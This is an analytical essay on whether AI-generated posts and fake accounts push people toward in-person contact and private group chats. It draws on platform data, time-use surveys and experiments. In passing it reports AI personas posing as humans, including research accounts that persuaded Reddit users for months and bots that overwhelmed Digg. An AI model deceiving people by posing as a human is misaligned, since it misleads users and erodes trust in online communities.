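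John Lalor, Nicholas Berente and Hani Safadi studied how bots changed conversation on Reddit, and published the results in *MIS Quarterly*. They analysed nearly 70 million posts from 2005 to 2019. According to ScienceBlog's *Social Media Bots Create More Chatter But Less Meaningful Conversation, Research Shows*, they tracked how bots altered who replied to whom. They separated "reflexive" bots, which produce and share content, from "supervisory" bots, which moderate discussions.

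Where bots were more active, people interacted with a wider variety of other people, but more of those contacts were a single post and fewer became conversations. Lalor's explanation is that bots now often answer posts that another person might have answered, which prevents an exchange between two people from starting. Reflexive bots helped users find more content and more people, though the connections tended to be superficial. Supervisory bots reduced human moderators' role in shaping community norms.

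Overall engagement went up, so a company that tracked only activity would have counted the bots as a success. But the exchanges through which strangers get to know each other became rarer. In the Møller experiment, activity also rose, but people did not rate the discussion any better.

The study is weaker evidence about today's AI personas, because its data end three years before ChatGPT and many bots at the time did not pretend to be human. One of ScienceBlog's examples, WikiTextBot, replied to any post that linked to Wikipedia with a summary of the page. Bots like this could have crowded out human replies by replying first, even if nobody distrusted them. Forum growth also complicates this kind of research, because a growing forum attracts both bots and newcomers, and newcomers would bring more one-off comments even without bots.

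Lalor also asks whether platforms should count bots as users. The answer affects the usage figures platforms report, because companies have considered placing AI characters among human accounts. A Meta vice president told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AIs to exist on its platforms "in the same way that accounts do", with biographies and profile pictures.

### Do AI posts get less engagement?

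Readers who dislike AI posts could stay on a platform and ignore them. Originality.ai tested this in its January 2026 study of 99 influential LinkedIn profiles by comparing the average number of likes and comments on posts its detector classed as "Likely AI" with the average on the rest. PPC Land gives results for nine fields.

| Field | AI posts | Human posts | AI as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
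| Leadership and inspiration | 2,635 | 1,504 | 175% |
| Finance and business | 127 | 118 | 108% |
| Technology and AI | 302 | 282 | 107% |
| Wellness and personal development | 252 | 325 | 78% |
| Career and talent | 224 | 332 | 67% |
| Government and public affairs | 5,145 | 8,524 | 60% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 116 | 208 | 56% |
| Marketing and branding | 207 | 771 | 27% |
| Innovation and strategy | 143 | 708 | 20% |

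Human posts did better in six fields and AI posts in three. PPC Land understates the largest gaps. It says that human posts on innovation got 80% more engagement than AI posts, but they got almost five times as much (708 compared with 143). The AI posts got 80% less than the human ones.

Even so, the comparison can't show that readers react less to posts because AI wrote them. The 99 profiles are spread over 11 fields, or about nine people per field, so one author with a huge following can largely determine a field's AI or human average. Government posts average thousands of reactions, which suggests that some of these authors are famous. If the most famous ones write their own posts, human posts will look popular for reasons unrelated to the writing. In wellness, the detector classed 92% of posts as AI, so the human average is based on very few posts. A better test would compare AI and human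 posts by the same person on similar topics.

Likes and comments may be fake. In January 2026 Tom Goodwin complained on X about a LinkedIn author whose posts attracted enormous engagement from people with seemingly real jobs. Goodwin couldn't tell whether they were fans or an engagement pod, a group whose members agree to react to one another's posts. Authors who automate their posts may be more likely to automate the likes and comments on them, which would make AI posts look more popular than they are.

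A smaller comparison comes from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents that Meta bought in March 2026. The technologist Ian Copeland reports in *Could AI be making social media feel more human than it is?* that the detection company GPTZero checked 134 Moltbook posts and classed 87% as machine-written. The 6% that humans wrote drew 42% of all engagement. But 6% of 134 is about eight posts, and on a site built for agents many of the replies presumably came from machines, so the result tells us little about what human readers prefer.

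More than a million people clicked LinkedIn's "AI slop" button in its first two weeks, Rogelberg reports, and LinkedIn said that posts it classes as slop were getting 40% fewer views than a few weeks before. A million is less than one in a thousand registered users, though many of the rest rarely log in. Those who clicked disliked AI posts enough to report them, but they were still using LinkedIn.

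### What happened to Digg

One platform, Digg, did close partly because of bots. Kevin Rose founded it in 2004 as a site where users submitted links and voted them up or down, and at its height it had around 40 million visitors a month. In 2025 he bought it back with Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian, who later said that much of the internet was dead. The new Digg opened to everyone in January 2026, after several months of paid early access. On 13 March it laid off most of its staff and shut its app.

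Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers appeared within hours of the launch. They had noticed that Google still treated Digg as an authoritative site, so a link from it could lift a page in search results. More sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts followed, and the company could not keep up. Digg used votes to decide what readers saw, so false votes damaged the main thing it offered. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, the company called bots an internet-wide problem that hit Digg harder "because trust is the product".

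Mezzell also gave reasons unrelated to fakes. Singh reported for Reuters that Digg had failed to find product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people wanted, against established platforms. In PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026), Mezzell admits that "we underestimated the gravitational pull of existing platforms". It was hard to persuade people to move, and even harder to get them to bring their friends.

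Digg is good evidence that fake engagement can ruin a site that relies on votes, especially a new one. When a site has few real users, a modest number of bots can decide what reaches the front page, and new accounts have no history for moderators to check. Digg is much weaker evidence for the forecast's fourth link. Mezzell said the company could not tell which votes were real, but he did not suggest that large numbers of users had left in disgust. The communities that kept people away from Digg were also online. By August, Digg had become an AI news aggregator.

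### Why people might distrust a platform and keep using it

The simplest reason people might keep using social platforms despite distrust is that many never expected sincerity there. Someone who already reads a colleague's LinkedIn post as self-promotion loses little if a chatbot polished it. Goffman's account of everyday life as a performance makes this attitude reasonable, since audiences don't usually leave because the performers are performing. Distrust would then change how people read posts, but not whether they open the app.

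People also use social platforms for entertainment, which doesn't depend on interacting with a real person. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's feeds have so far had two sources of content, posts from friends and accounts that people follow, and posts from creators they don't. AI would add a third, a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". Fake friends do less harm to a feed when more of it comes from AI or from creators people don't follow. Ofcom found that some men now watch YouTube and almost nothing else, and said that YouTube's algorithm and search make it easy to find something interesting.

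Others need the platforms to earn a living. Ofcom interviewed people who sell clothes semi-professionally on online marketplaces and people who run small shops on Facebook. A freelancer who thinks half of LinkedIn is machine-written may still need to use it because clients look there. Worse posts don't reduce the income such people would lose by leaving.

Staying can also be a group habit, because anyone who leaves alone misses what everyone else is doing. The Algorithmic Bridge cites research, publicised by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which young people said they would prefer that TikTok and Instagram had never been invented, though they use them. Mezzell met the same obstacle when he tried to attract people away from their existing communities.

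Copeland suggests that fakes could even increase use. If a reply from an AI agent makes someone feel noticed, they may post again and stay longer, which benefits a company that sells advertising. He says regulation, discomfort among advertisers, or a backlash large enough to show in quarterly results could stop this, but each would first require someone to prove that the engagement was synthetic, which is getting harder. LinkedIn, however, cut the reach of AI posts in 2026 without waiting for proof about any particular account, apparently because it thought users' complaints were reason enough. But a professional network sells access to real people, so it has more to lose from fakes than an entertainment feed does.

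The figures for users and time spent fit this case well, but they don't show that distrust has no effect, because nobody can observe how much time people would have spent on Instagram without AI posts. In Campante and colleagues' experiment, a reminder about AI pictures changed visits to the newspaper by 2.5%. A loss of that size on Instagram would be hidden by a double-digit rise from better recommendations. Experiments that pay people to leave social media don't answer the question either, because they measure what happens after people leave, not whether distrust would make them leave.

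The case for "no change" is weakest for posting. If Ofcom's trend is roughly right, a fifth of the people who used to post have stopped, which could raise the proportion of AI posts even if nobody makes more of them. Suppose that every active user writes one post and that a platform has 20 AI posts for every 61 by people, so AI writes about 25% of the total. If the 61 fall to 49, the AI share rises to 29%. People who stopped posting to protect their privacy would then have made the feed less human for those who stayed, without having lost any trust in it.

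## Whether people are meeting in person more

Someone who stops posting online may be seeing friends more or watching more television. Finding out which requires a record of how people spend their whole day, and the United States government has kept one since 2003.

### Twenty years of American diaries

For the American Time Use Survey, interviewers phone one person aged 15 or over in each chosen household and ask what they did the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and for how long. Coders then sort the answers into categories. "Socializing and communicating" covers face-to-face conversation and hosting or attending social functions. Phone calls, texts and video calls go into a separate category.

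Americans spent an average of 47 minutes a day socialising in 2003, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time-Use Survey* (2004). The bureau's latest release, *American Time Use Survey* (2026), gives 41 minutes for 2015 and 35 for 2025. These averages include people who did not socialise on the day surveyed.

The table shows the change by age, in minutes a day. The 2019 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Men spent 5.5 hours per day in leisure activities, women 4.9 hours* (2020), the 2024 figures from its *Average hours per day spent in selected leisure and sports activities*, and the 2025 figures from its *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026).

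| Age | 2003 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 15 and over | 47 | 38 | 35 | 35 |
| 15 to 24 | 61 | 39 | 37 | 35 |
| 25 to 34 | 47 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
| 35 to 44 | 41 | 35 | 34 | 35 |
| 45 to 54 | 43 | 35 | 37 | 34 |
| 55 to 64 | 42 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| 65 and over | 46 | 40 | 34 | 34 |

Some of these figures are approximate and could be wrong by a minute or two. The 2003 figures by age and the 2019 total are midpoints between the averages for men and women. The 2019 figures for the youngest and oldest groups combine two narrower age bands.

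Time spent socialising has fallen most among young Americans. In 2003 they socialised for 14 minutes a day more than the average American, but by 2025 they socialised no more than average. They lost 26 minutes a day over that period, 22 of them by 2019, before the pandemic and well before ChatGPT.

The whole decline in socialising in person since 2015 comes from people doing it on fewer days. In 2015, 38% of people socialised on an average day, which works out at about 108 minutes each. In 2025, 30% did, for about 115 minutes each. The share was also 30% in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* (2025).

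The socialising category misses much in-person contact because coders count only a person's main activity. They record dinner with friends as eating and a run with a club as exercise, so people who logged off and joined running clubs would barely change the socialising figure. Time spent on exercise and sport rose from 18 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2025, but that total includes people who run alone as well as those in clubs.

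### What a break in the trend would look like

Because in-person contact has been declining for so long, low figures today are not evidence that AI is isolating people, and a small rise would not be evidence that it is driving them together. To show a retreat offline, the figures would have to change direction after 2022 and rise by more than the expected recovery after pandemic restrictions ended.

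Socialising fell from 47 minutes a day in 2003 to 38 in 2019, or a little over half a minute a year. If that pre-pandemic trend had roughly continued, the average would have reached about 35 minutes in 2025, which is the actual figure. In the three years since ChatGPT appeared, the average has gone from 34 minutes in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports activities for the civilian population*, to 35 and stayed there.

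The decline may have paused, since the figures have been flat for three years. But the bureau interviewed only about 6,100 people in 2025, compared with 21,000 in 2003, so a change of a minute can easily be noise. The government shutdown also stopped all interviews from 1 October to 12 November 2025, so the survey has almost no data on how people spent those weeks.

These diaries don't show Americans cutting back on screens either. Time spent on games and leisure computer use, including social media, rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025. That category also includes board games, but they are unlikely to explain a 12-minute rise.

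Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, lists the usual explanations for the long decline in socializing. People interact through phones, more of them work from home, houses and televisions are bigger, and almost any restaurant will deliver. Cafes, libraries, museums and churches have also closed. None of these causes depends on AI, and distrust of strangers online would not reverse any of them, so people who quit Instagram would still have fewer places to meet.

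### Canada and Europe

Canada's figures go back further, to 1986. The share of Canadians who saw friends on an average day fell from 47.9% that year to 19.3% in 2022, according to Statistics Canada's *Time pressure and time spent with friends over the last 30 years* (2025). Among those who did see friends, time with them fell from 5.0 hours to 3.8. Multiplying the share by the hours gives an average across all Canadians of about 144 minutes a day in 1986 and 44 in 2022. These averages are higher than the American ones because Statistics Canada counts any waking activity, apart from personal care, during which a friend was present.

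Over roughly the same period, Canadians came to want more of this contact. The share who worried that they did not spend enough time with family and friends rose from 33.7% in 1992 to 46.3% in 2022. The forecast is that people will value meeting more and do more of it, but over those three decades Canadians valued it more while doing less of it. Part of the worry probably results from the loss of contact.

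In 21 European countries, the share of people who got together with friends every day fell from 21% in 2006 to 16% in 2015 and 12% in 2022, according to the OECD's *Trends in social connections*. The decline was just over half a percentage point a year both before and after 2015, so the pandemic did not obviously speed it up for the population as a whole. Among people aged 16 to 24, the share fell from 53% to 44% by 2015 and another 8 points by 2022. Daily contact with friends by phone, text or internet rose from 24% to 28%. Europeans were replacing some meetings with messages, the reverse of the forecast shift.

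Both series end too early to test what happened after ChatGPT's release. In Scotland, where newer data are available, 68% of adults met friends, relatives, neighbours or colleagues socially at least once a week in 2024, compared with 69% in 2022, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Household Survey 2024 findings*. Changes in England will be harder to track because the official *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* dropped the question on how often people meet in person.

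### What people do when they leave

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform test the last step in the forecast, that less use leads to more in-person contact. National averages cannot show what a particular person does after leaving.

The best-known study is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues. They recruited American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 1,700 people would accept $102 or less. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate and compared that group with the rest.

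Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, rather than simply moving to other social networks. They reported being slightly happier, knew less about the news, and continued to use Facebook less after the payments ended.

Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers got a different result with 122 students, in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* (2022). Half the students were limited to ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, and software recorded device use. These students moved the time to instant messaging, which was not limited, and their total time on devices did not fall. Their wellbeing and grades did not change. Students who message friends instead of scrolling may have more real contact than before, but not more face-to-face contact.

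The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Allcott's participants gave up one network completely and had named a price for doing so. The students still had a few minutes on each service and could message their friends on other apps. If fakes drive people out of open feeds but not out of group chats, their situation will be more like the students'.

A broader restriction freed more time in an experiment that Noah Castelo and colleagues published in 2025. The 467 participants agreed to have an app block mobile internet on their phones for two weeks, while calls and texts still worked. Phone use fell from over five hours a day to under three, and participants reported more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors. The app also blocked internet messaging services, so nobody could switch to an online group chat on their phone.

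### A fortnight without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial, in which 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day agreed to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. One group gave them up for two weeks. The comparison group gave them up for one day, so that both groups would feel they were in the same sort of study. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, and participants answered short surveys every day.

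The two-week group reported more in-person interactions than the comparison group, by 0.18 of a standard deviation. This is a small effect, equivalent to moving someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. They also felt slightly less lonely, and still did two weeks after the trial. The time they spent working did not change significantly.

The evidence on time spent socialising is weaker. Zhao and colleagues write in their summary that this time rose significantly, but the average difference between the groups over the fortnight was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The gap between the groups did widen significantly from day to day. All of the evidence is self-reported, and participants knew which group they were in.

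Participants used the assistants mostly for productive tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Their explanations for the change were mostly mundane. About 19% of the written answers described seeking more interaction, 9% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and 8% mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Participants were as likely to report little or no change in their social lives as an improvement (42% each).

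This result supports one part of the forecasters' view, that people will see more of each other if something takes them off their screens. But here contact rose when the AI was gone, partly because people had to ask a colleague or a relative instead. The spread of useful assistants has the opposite effect, because it removes small reasons to talk to someone. If that effect is real, it applies to people who trust AI and like using it, while fakes on social networks give a reason to meet in person only to people who mind them.

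### From minutes offline to minutes together

A simple calculation shows how much in-person contact to expect from a given fall in use. The change in a population's average is

ΔS = f × m × s,

where f is the share of people who leave a platform, m is the minutes a day each of them gets back, and s is the fraction of those minutes they spend with other people in person.

Allcott's experiment gives m = 60. It doesn't give s in a form that fits the formula, but American time-use diaries provide a starting point. Americans have 4.54 hours of leisure a day, excluding games and computer use, and spend 0.58 of those hours socialising and 2.61 watching television. Someone who divided a free hour in the same proportions would spend about 8 more minutes with other people and 34 more watching television.

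If one American in ten left Facebook on those terms, the national average for socialising would rise by 0.8 minutes a day. The average already moves by about that much from year to year, so the change wouldn't stand out in the survey. About four in five Americans would have to leave to bring the average back to its 2015 level of 41 minutes. Cutting back has less effect than leaving. Someone who spends an hour a day on Facebook and cuts that by 10% frees six minutes, and spends less than one of them with other people.

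The fraction s could be much higher for people who leave because they want real company. If they spent half the freed hour with others, one person in ten leaving would add three minutes to the average. A rise that large would stand out after three flat years, and the diaries don't show one. They are evidence against a large retreat by sociable people, but they can't rule out a small one.

Giving up the hour of scrolling may also free less time than it seems, because people often scroll while doing something else, such as watching television. Meeting a friend also takes a block of time that suits both people, which six scattered minutes do not provide.

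### Job interviews and exams

Hiring and exams are the clearest cases of people meeting in person because of AI fakery, since the organisations involved give that as their reason.

In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews to make sure candidates had the fundamentals. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that August that Cisco and McKinsey were also meeting some candidates in person. Companies are doing this because applicants can read answers from a chatbot during a video call, and because some pose as someone else by altering their face or voice on the screen.

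The research firm Gartner surveyed 3,000 job candidates in 2025, and 6% admitted to interview fraud, either by posing as someone else or by having someone pose as them. The true share may be higher, since candidates have a reason not to admit this. Gartner also predicted that one in four candidate profiles worldwide would be fake by 2028, but that is a guess, and a fake profile takes far less effort than a fake interview. Applicants seemed to welcome in-person interviews, as 62% said they would be more likely to apply for a job that required them.

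Exams are also moving back to in person. American universities have returned to supervised, handwritten tests in paper booklets called "blue books". *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that blue book sales had risen in a year by more than 30% at Texas A&M University and by nearly 50% at the University of Florida. In December 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a professional body based in Britain, said it would stop most remote exams from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with the methods of cheating. It had introduced remote exams during the pandemic.

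Doug Belshaw's *Post-digital authenticity* quotes the blogger Ava's view that the way to judge students and job applicants now is to meet them and watch them solve problems. Neither writer gives figures, but the argument follows from the loss of written signals of ability. Employers on Freelancer.com stopped learning much from cover letters after AI made good ones easy to write, and an interview in the same room is much harder to fake.

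In-person job interviews and exams have little to do with friendship, though. The time-use survey counts interviews as work-related activities and exams as education, so a return to both would not change the figure for socialising. Even if the survey counted interviews as socialising, four extra one-hour interviews a year would add only about 40 seconds a day. Employers and universities also decide whether to hold these meetings in person, whereas the forecast is about people choosing to spend their own time together.

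The cases show that institutions return to meeting in person when they have a lot to lose from a fake and can require people to attend. Friends and strangers on social networks can't require that of one another, and they have easier ways to check, such as a phone call or a question only the real person could answer.

### Events, clubs and dating

Much of the optimism about in-person life comes from companies that sell tickets. The ticketing site Eventbrite reported in 2025 that 95% of the 18- to 35-year-olds it surveyed were interested in exploring their online interests at in-person events. Almost anyone would say they were interested, since the question doesn't mention the price, the journey or whether a friend can come. Eventbrite also earns a fee on each paid ticket.

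Ticket counts are better evidence, but they also need care. Eventbrite said that attendance at its dating and singles events in the United States rose 42% between 2022 and 2023. This is one company's count of a small category, at a time when people were still returning to crowded rooms after the pandemic. Live Nation, the largest concert promoter, counted 98 million visits to its events in 2019 and 151 million in 2024. But it bought a large Mexican promoter between those years, and it counts the same fan again at each concert. Concert attendance could also rise while people spend fewer evenings with friends.

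Official surveys ask a sample of the whole population, including people who never buy a ticket. For England, the *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) covers participation over the previous 12 months and gives no sign of a general return to events:

| Activity in England | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical engagement with the arts | 90% | 83% |
| Watching live sport in person | 30% | 30% |
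| Formal volunteering in the last 12 months | 28% | 31% |

The sharp fall in reported arts engagement may be partly an artefact, because officials switched surveys in the middle of the year and most of the answers came from the new one. "Physical" engagement also includes reading a book or a printed newspaper at home, and reading was the most common activity, at 56%. A decline in reading would lower the figure even if theatre attendance did not fall.

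Attendance at live sport is a clearer measure because it always happens in person, and the *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* found no significant change in it. Volunteering is the best evidence for the forecast. The same survey shows it rising from its lowest levels, with the share who volunteer at least once a month going from 17% to 18%. But the share who volunteer at least once a year was 37% in 2019/20, and the rise has reversed only a third of the fall since then. People can also volunteer from home, so the rise may not all be in face-to-face contact.

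Clubs are harder to measure. CTV News' *The Winnipeg group helping people create friendships* describes a singles club in Manitoba with up to 50 events a month, including pickleball, card games and Sunday brunches. Its organiser says it isn't a dating group, though some members find love. The same story reports that Canadians are spending less time with friends. This is consistent with the club's success, since people may join because they no longer make friends at work, at church or in the street. Such clubs show demand for company, but a country could have many more of them while the average person saw friends less.

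Dating apps have lost users, which fits Doucet's scenario in which men and women no longer believe their matches are real. In Britain, Ofcom reported that Tinder lost nearly 600,000 adult users between May 2023 and May 2024, and that Hinge and Bumble also lost users. But users also complain of cost and boredom, and people who delete an app may date less instead of dating offline. Testing the forecast would require following people who quit because of fakes and recording how many dates they went on afterwards.

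### Who can go offline

Meeting in person requires nearby people, transport, health and often money. The investor Marc Andreessen coined the phrase "reality privilege" for the division between people with stimulating surroundings and people who find more fulfilment online. In an essay on Meta's plans for AI users, Katherine Dee (UnHerd, 2025) applies the phrase to attempts to get young people off social media. She asks what happens to someone in "Nowhere, Ohio" whose main connection to the wider world is a phone. If better-off people leave social media to AI accounts and spend their time together in person, those who remain online lose the people they used to meet there.

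The evidence for such a division depends on the measure used. In England, 70% of people in the most deprived tenth of areas engaged physically with the arts in 2025/26, compared with 91% in the least deprived. Of those who did not take part, 25% said they could not afford to. Reading accounts for part of this gap, but the pattern fits the idea that paid activities favour the better-off.

Among full-time workers in the United States, however, the lowest-paid quarter did slightly more ordinary socialising than the highest-paid quarter in 2025, at 33 minutes a day compared with 29. Education made little difference. Possible reasons for the pay difference are that talking to a neighbour is free and that highly paid people have less leisure. In Europe, though, daily meetings with friends fell most between 2015 and 2022 among people who were young, single, unemployed or on low incomes, so money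 and work may matter more for keeping contact than for having it in the first place.

Disability is a more consistent barrier. The *Community Life Survey 2024/25* (2025) found that 87% of disabled adults in England had people they could call on if they wanted company, compared with 94% of other adults. It also found that 14% of disabled adults felt lonely often or always, compared with 3% of other adults. For some disabled adults, an online group may be the main alternative to being alone, so losing trust in strangers online would harm them more than people with busy social lives.

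Ava makes this point about people in rural areas, disabled and chronically ill people, and queer people who live far from others like them. These groups already found it easier to meet people online. National averages can hide this. Rural adults in England are less often lonely than urban ones (5% against 7%), but a gay teenager in a village may still have no one to talk to. When fakes flood the internet, that teenager loses one form of contact, and no other form becomes easier to get.

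*The AI-hooked younger generation is sourcing chatbot help even for in-person talks* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that members of Generation Z increasingly use chatbots to prepare for dates, texts and face-to-face conversations, and that experts warn this could weaken their trust in their own judgement. Someone who has rehearsed a difficult talk with a chatbot may repeat its suggestions. Meeting in person still proves that someone is there, and they still have to answer questions they haven't prepared for, but it offers less proof than it used to that their words are their own. The forecast expects people to meet in person partly to get that proof.

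## Private groups and proof of identity

Meeting someone in person is one way to find out whether they are real, but people can also look for proof online. In his 2023 reply to Philosophy Bear's advice to log off, Scott Alexander argued that if the internet ever got bad enough to justify logging off, social media companies would have strong reasons to introduce harsh measures against bots, and users would have strong reasons to tolerate them.

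### Alexander's case for filtering

Personal connections and community norms can filter out fake engagement. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he was already living in a version of the chatbot apocalypse, because he is a well-known blogger and crowds of strangers fake shallow friendships with him to win support for their causes. He shuts almost all of them out by talking mainly to people he knows, people others vouch for and people who have said something original. Less famous users gather in communities that feel like villages, with jargon and standards of debate that he thought ordinary chatbots probably couldn't match.

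Other filters are technical. Alexander didn't know how long CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, would keep working, and he noted that people can forge driving licences and videos. He thought that, at worst, a company such as Google could vouch that an account had received normal-looking messages for many years. If nothing else worked, sites could charge for accounts. A propagandist could pay for one account but not for thousands, and moderators would notice one account that messaged thousands of people.

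Alexander also expected fear of a backlash to restrain chatbot operators. If a friend he had talked to every day for a year turned out to be a chatbot run by Pepsi, he wrote, he would never buy another can. That argument works for companies and governments with a reputation to protect but not for anonymous scammers, and he thought the most likely main use of these chatbots was promoting cryptocurrency scams.

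He conceded that filtering would prevent some chance friendships. A woman he didn't know once messaged him on Facebook asking to be his friend. He was about to block her as obvious spam when she added that she read his blog, and they had a good conversation. He expected to block more people like her once chatbots could write that line too, though he thought the effect might be small. The same loss appeared in the filter calculation, where even a useful filter blocked some real senders.

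Alexander ended with forecasts for 2030 and gave each a probability:

| Forecast for 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of his readers will report a good friend of more than a month who was secretly a chatbot, or who they strongly suspect was one | 95% |
| His readers' median estimate of the share of secret chatbots among the people they follow on Twitter will be 5% or less | 85% |
| That median estimate will be 1% or less | 60% |
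| No AI will be able to write blog posts as good as one of his better ones | 45% |
| Humans will write most of the top ten politics blogs on Substack | 90% |

Alexander thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would match his better posts by 2030, so his optimism about filters didn't depend on chatbots staying bad at writing.

A weakness of the forecasts about friends and followed accounts is that they depend on what his readers notice or suspect. If AI personas became impossible to detect, readers would report very few chatbot friends even if they had many, and these forecasts would still come true. His readers may also choose their online company more carefully than most people do.

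### How the filters have held up

Social filters have had mixed results since 2023. The r/changemyview forum has active moderators, its own rules and a culture of careful argument, yet the Zurich researchers' accounts persuaded people there for months. But the forum has millions of members, who mostly don't know one another. The rock climbers whom Segersven and Henttonen describe were a closer-knit group, and the model struggled to pass as one of them.

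Checking for mutual contacts also still helps. TechSpective (2026) describes one LinkedIn user's experience that scammers and people pushing disinformation almost never share a contact with them. Someone who answers only friends of friends would avoid most of these people, but would also miss honest strangers.

Technical filters catch many fakes and miss others, as Reddit's did with the Zurich accounts. LinkedIn blocks automated comments in bulk, while Digg could not cope with its fakes. That fits Alexander's view that large companies have the means and the motive to keep their sites usable, but it puts new competitors at a disadvantage.

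Charging for accounts looks like a weaker defense than Alexander hoped. At $5 a month each, a thousand accounts would cost $5,000 a month, compared with a one-off $110 or so for the codes to verify a thousand LinkedIn accounts today. That would stop a hobbyist, and perhaps a propagandist who gains little from each reader. But according to Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* (June 2025), Inmailers, a company that sent sales messages through other people's LinkedIn profiles, charged just under $3,500 a month for up to 10,000 messages. Its clients were therefore willing to pay about 35 cents a message. Scammers can afford fees too, and Alexander expected them to use chatbots most.

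### Dark forests and group chats

People were moving their conversations out of public view years before ChatGPT. In *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* (2019), Yancey Strickler, a cofounder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, thought the public internet was becoming like a forest at night, which seems empty because the animals keep quiet to avoid predators. He took the image from the science fiction writer Liu Cixin, whose novels explain the silence of the universe in the same way. Strickler thought people were avoiding advertising, tracking, trolling and hype by talking in newsletters, Slack channels, private Instagram accounts and text groups. He sent the essay to a private list of 500 people before he published it.

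Strickler's 2019 list of predators doesn't include AI personas, because they were hardly a concern then. So if private groups keep growing, AI may be adding to an older trend or may have nothing to do with it.

Strickler also had doubts about his own retreat. He had taken social apps off his phone and felt happier, but friends and relatives who would have liked his family's news no longer got it. He warned that if many people abandon the big platforms, those who stay will have nearly as large an audience to influence, and those who left will have less say in a world they still live in.

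By 2025, the reasons given for moving to private groups had come to include fakes. In *The Last Days Of Social Media*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, describes feeds full of AI spam and bots posing as flirtatious women. He says users are drifting to group chats, Discord servers and small networks, "a billion little gardens". He argues that these places keep bots out because they often charge for entry or have strict moderators. He also thinks that people there stop performing for an algorithm and speak to others they have chosen. Goffman would still see a performance in a group chat, but for an audience that knows the performer.

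O'Sullivan's figures are weaker evidence that open networks are declining than his essay suggests. He notes that Threads fell from around 50 million daily Android users at its launch in 2023 to 10 million a month later, but Threads has since overtaken X. He also reports that the average post on Facebook and X gets very little engagement and that Instagram's rate fell 24% in a year. But engagement per post can fall because there are more posts, even if nobody has become less active. If people like the same number of posts a day while accounts publish twice as many, the average post gets half as many likes. O'Sullivan concedes that time spent on the platforms remains high and that many people "seem to be fine with slop".

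Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, made the boldest version of this prediction on X in February 2026. According to gentic.news' *The Great Digital Migration* (2026), he wrote that human interaction "is going to shift to discords and group chats, invite-only", leaving the open web to AI agents "lurking amongst the ruins". He added that everything public would be Moltbook, the AI agents' forum. In the quoted lines, he doesn't say when the shift will happen or how far it will go. Like Doucet, he expects people to give up on the public internet, but he expects them to regroup online.

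The blog post *As social networks fill up with AI slop* similarly argues from Pangram's data that AI text is making platforms "unusable" and driving people to group chats. Pangram measured the AI text but not its effect on users. Time spent on Instagram and Facebook grew over the same year, which suggests that most users still find them usable.

Figures on private groups are scarcer than figures on feeds. Discord, an app where people join chat servers, had 200 million active users, up from 100 million in 2020, according to Binsider's *Group chats beat Twitter*. But a Discord server can be a group of five friends or a public community of many thousands, and the total doesn't separate the two. Much of the growth may also have come during the pandemic, when people could not meet in person.

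Two surveys described earlier provide more evidence in the same direction. Fewer British social media users post, share or comment, while more Europeans contact friends every day by phone, text or internet. Neither survey tracked the same people as they moved from public posts to private messages. The best evidence of a switch is the experiment in which students on a ten-minute daily limit for Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat shifted that time to instant messaging. But they switched because of a limit, and distrust might have a different effect.

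Private groups solve the lemons problem by excluding strangers. This suits people who already have friends to invite them, but newcomers have to meet people somewhere first. If open platforms fill with fakes, newcomers will have worse places to meet people online, while existing group chats carry on as before.

### Demoting AI posts on LinkedIn

Platforms can also filter posts for their users. In July 2026, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button to the options menu on posts, mainly so that users' reports could train its software. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Srinivasan, LinkedIn's product chief, wrote, "Slop is hard to define and the definition changes." Srinivasan also said the tool would let authors know when a post sounds inauthentic.

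The button can't account for all of the 40% fall in views of slop that Rogelberg reports, because LinkedIn was tightening its bot detection at the same time. LinkedIn's own software also decides what counts as slop, so when people learn to disguise AI posts well enough to avoid detection, the measured views of slop fall even though readers see just as much.

LinkedIn leaves most generic AI posts up but shows them mainly to the author's own network, and in early tests its software correctly identified generic content 94% of the time, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update*. The company hasn't published how often the software wrongly flags posts that aren't generic. If 400 of every 1,000 posts were generic, the software would catch 376 of them at the 94% rate. If it also flagged 5% of the other 600, 30 posts would lose readers by mistake, making up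 about 7% of all flagged posts. If it flagged 20% of the other 600, mistakes would make up nearly a quarter.

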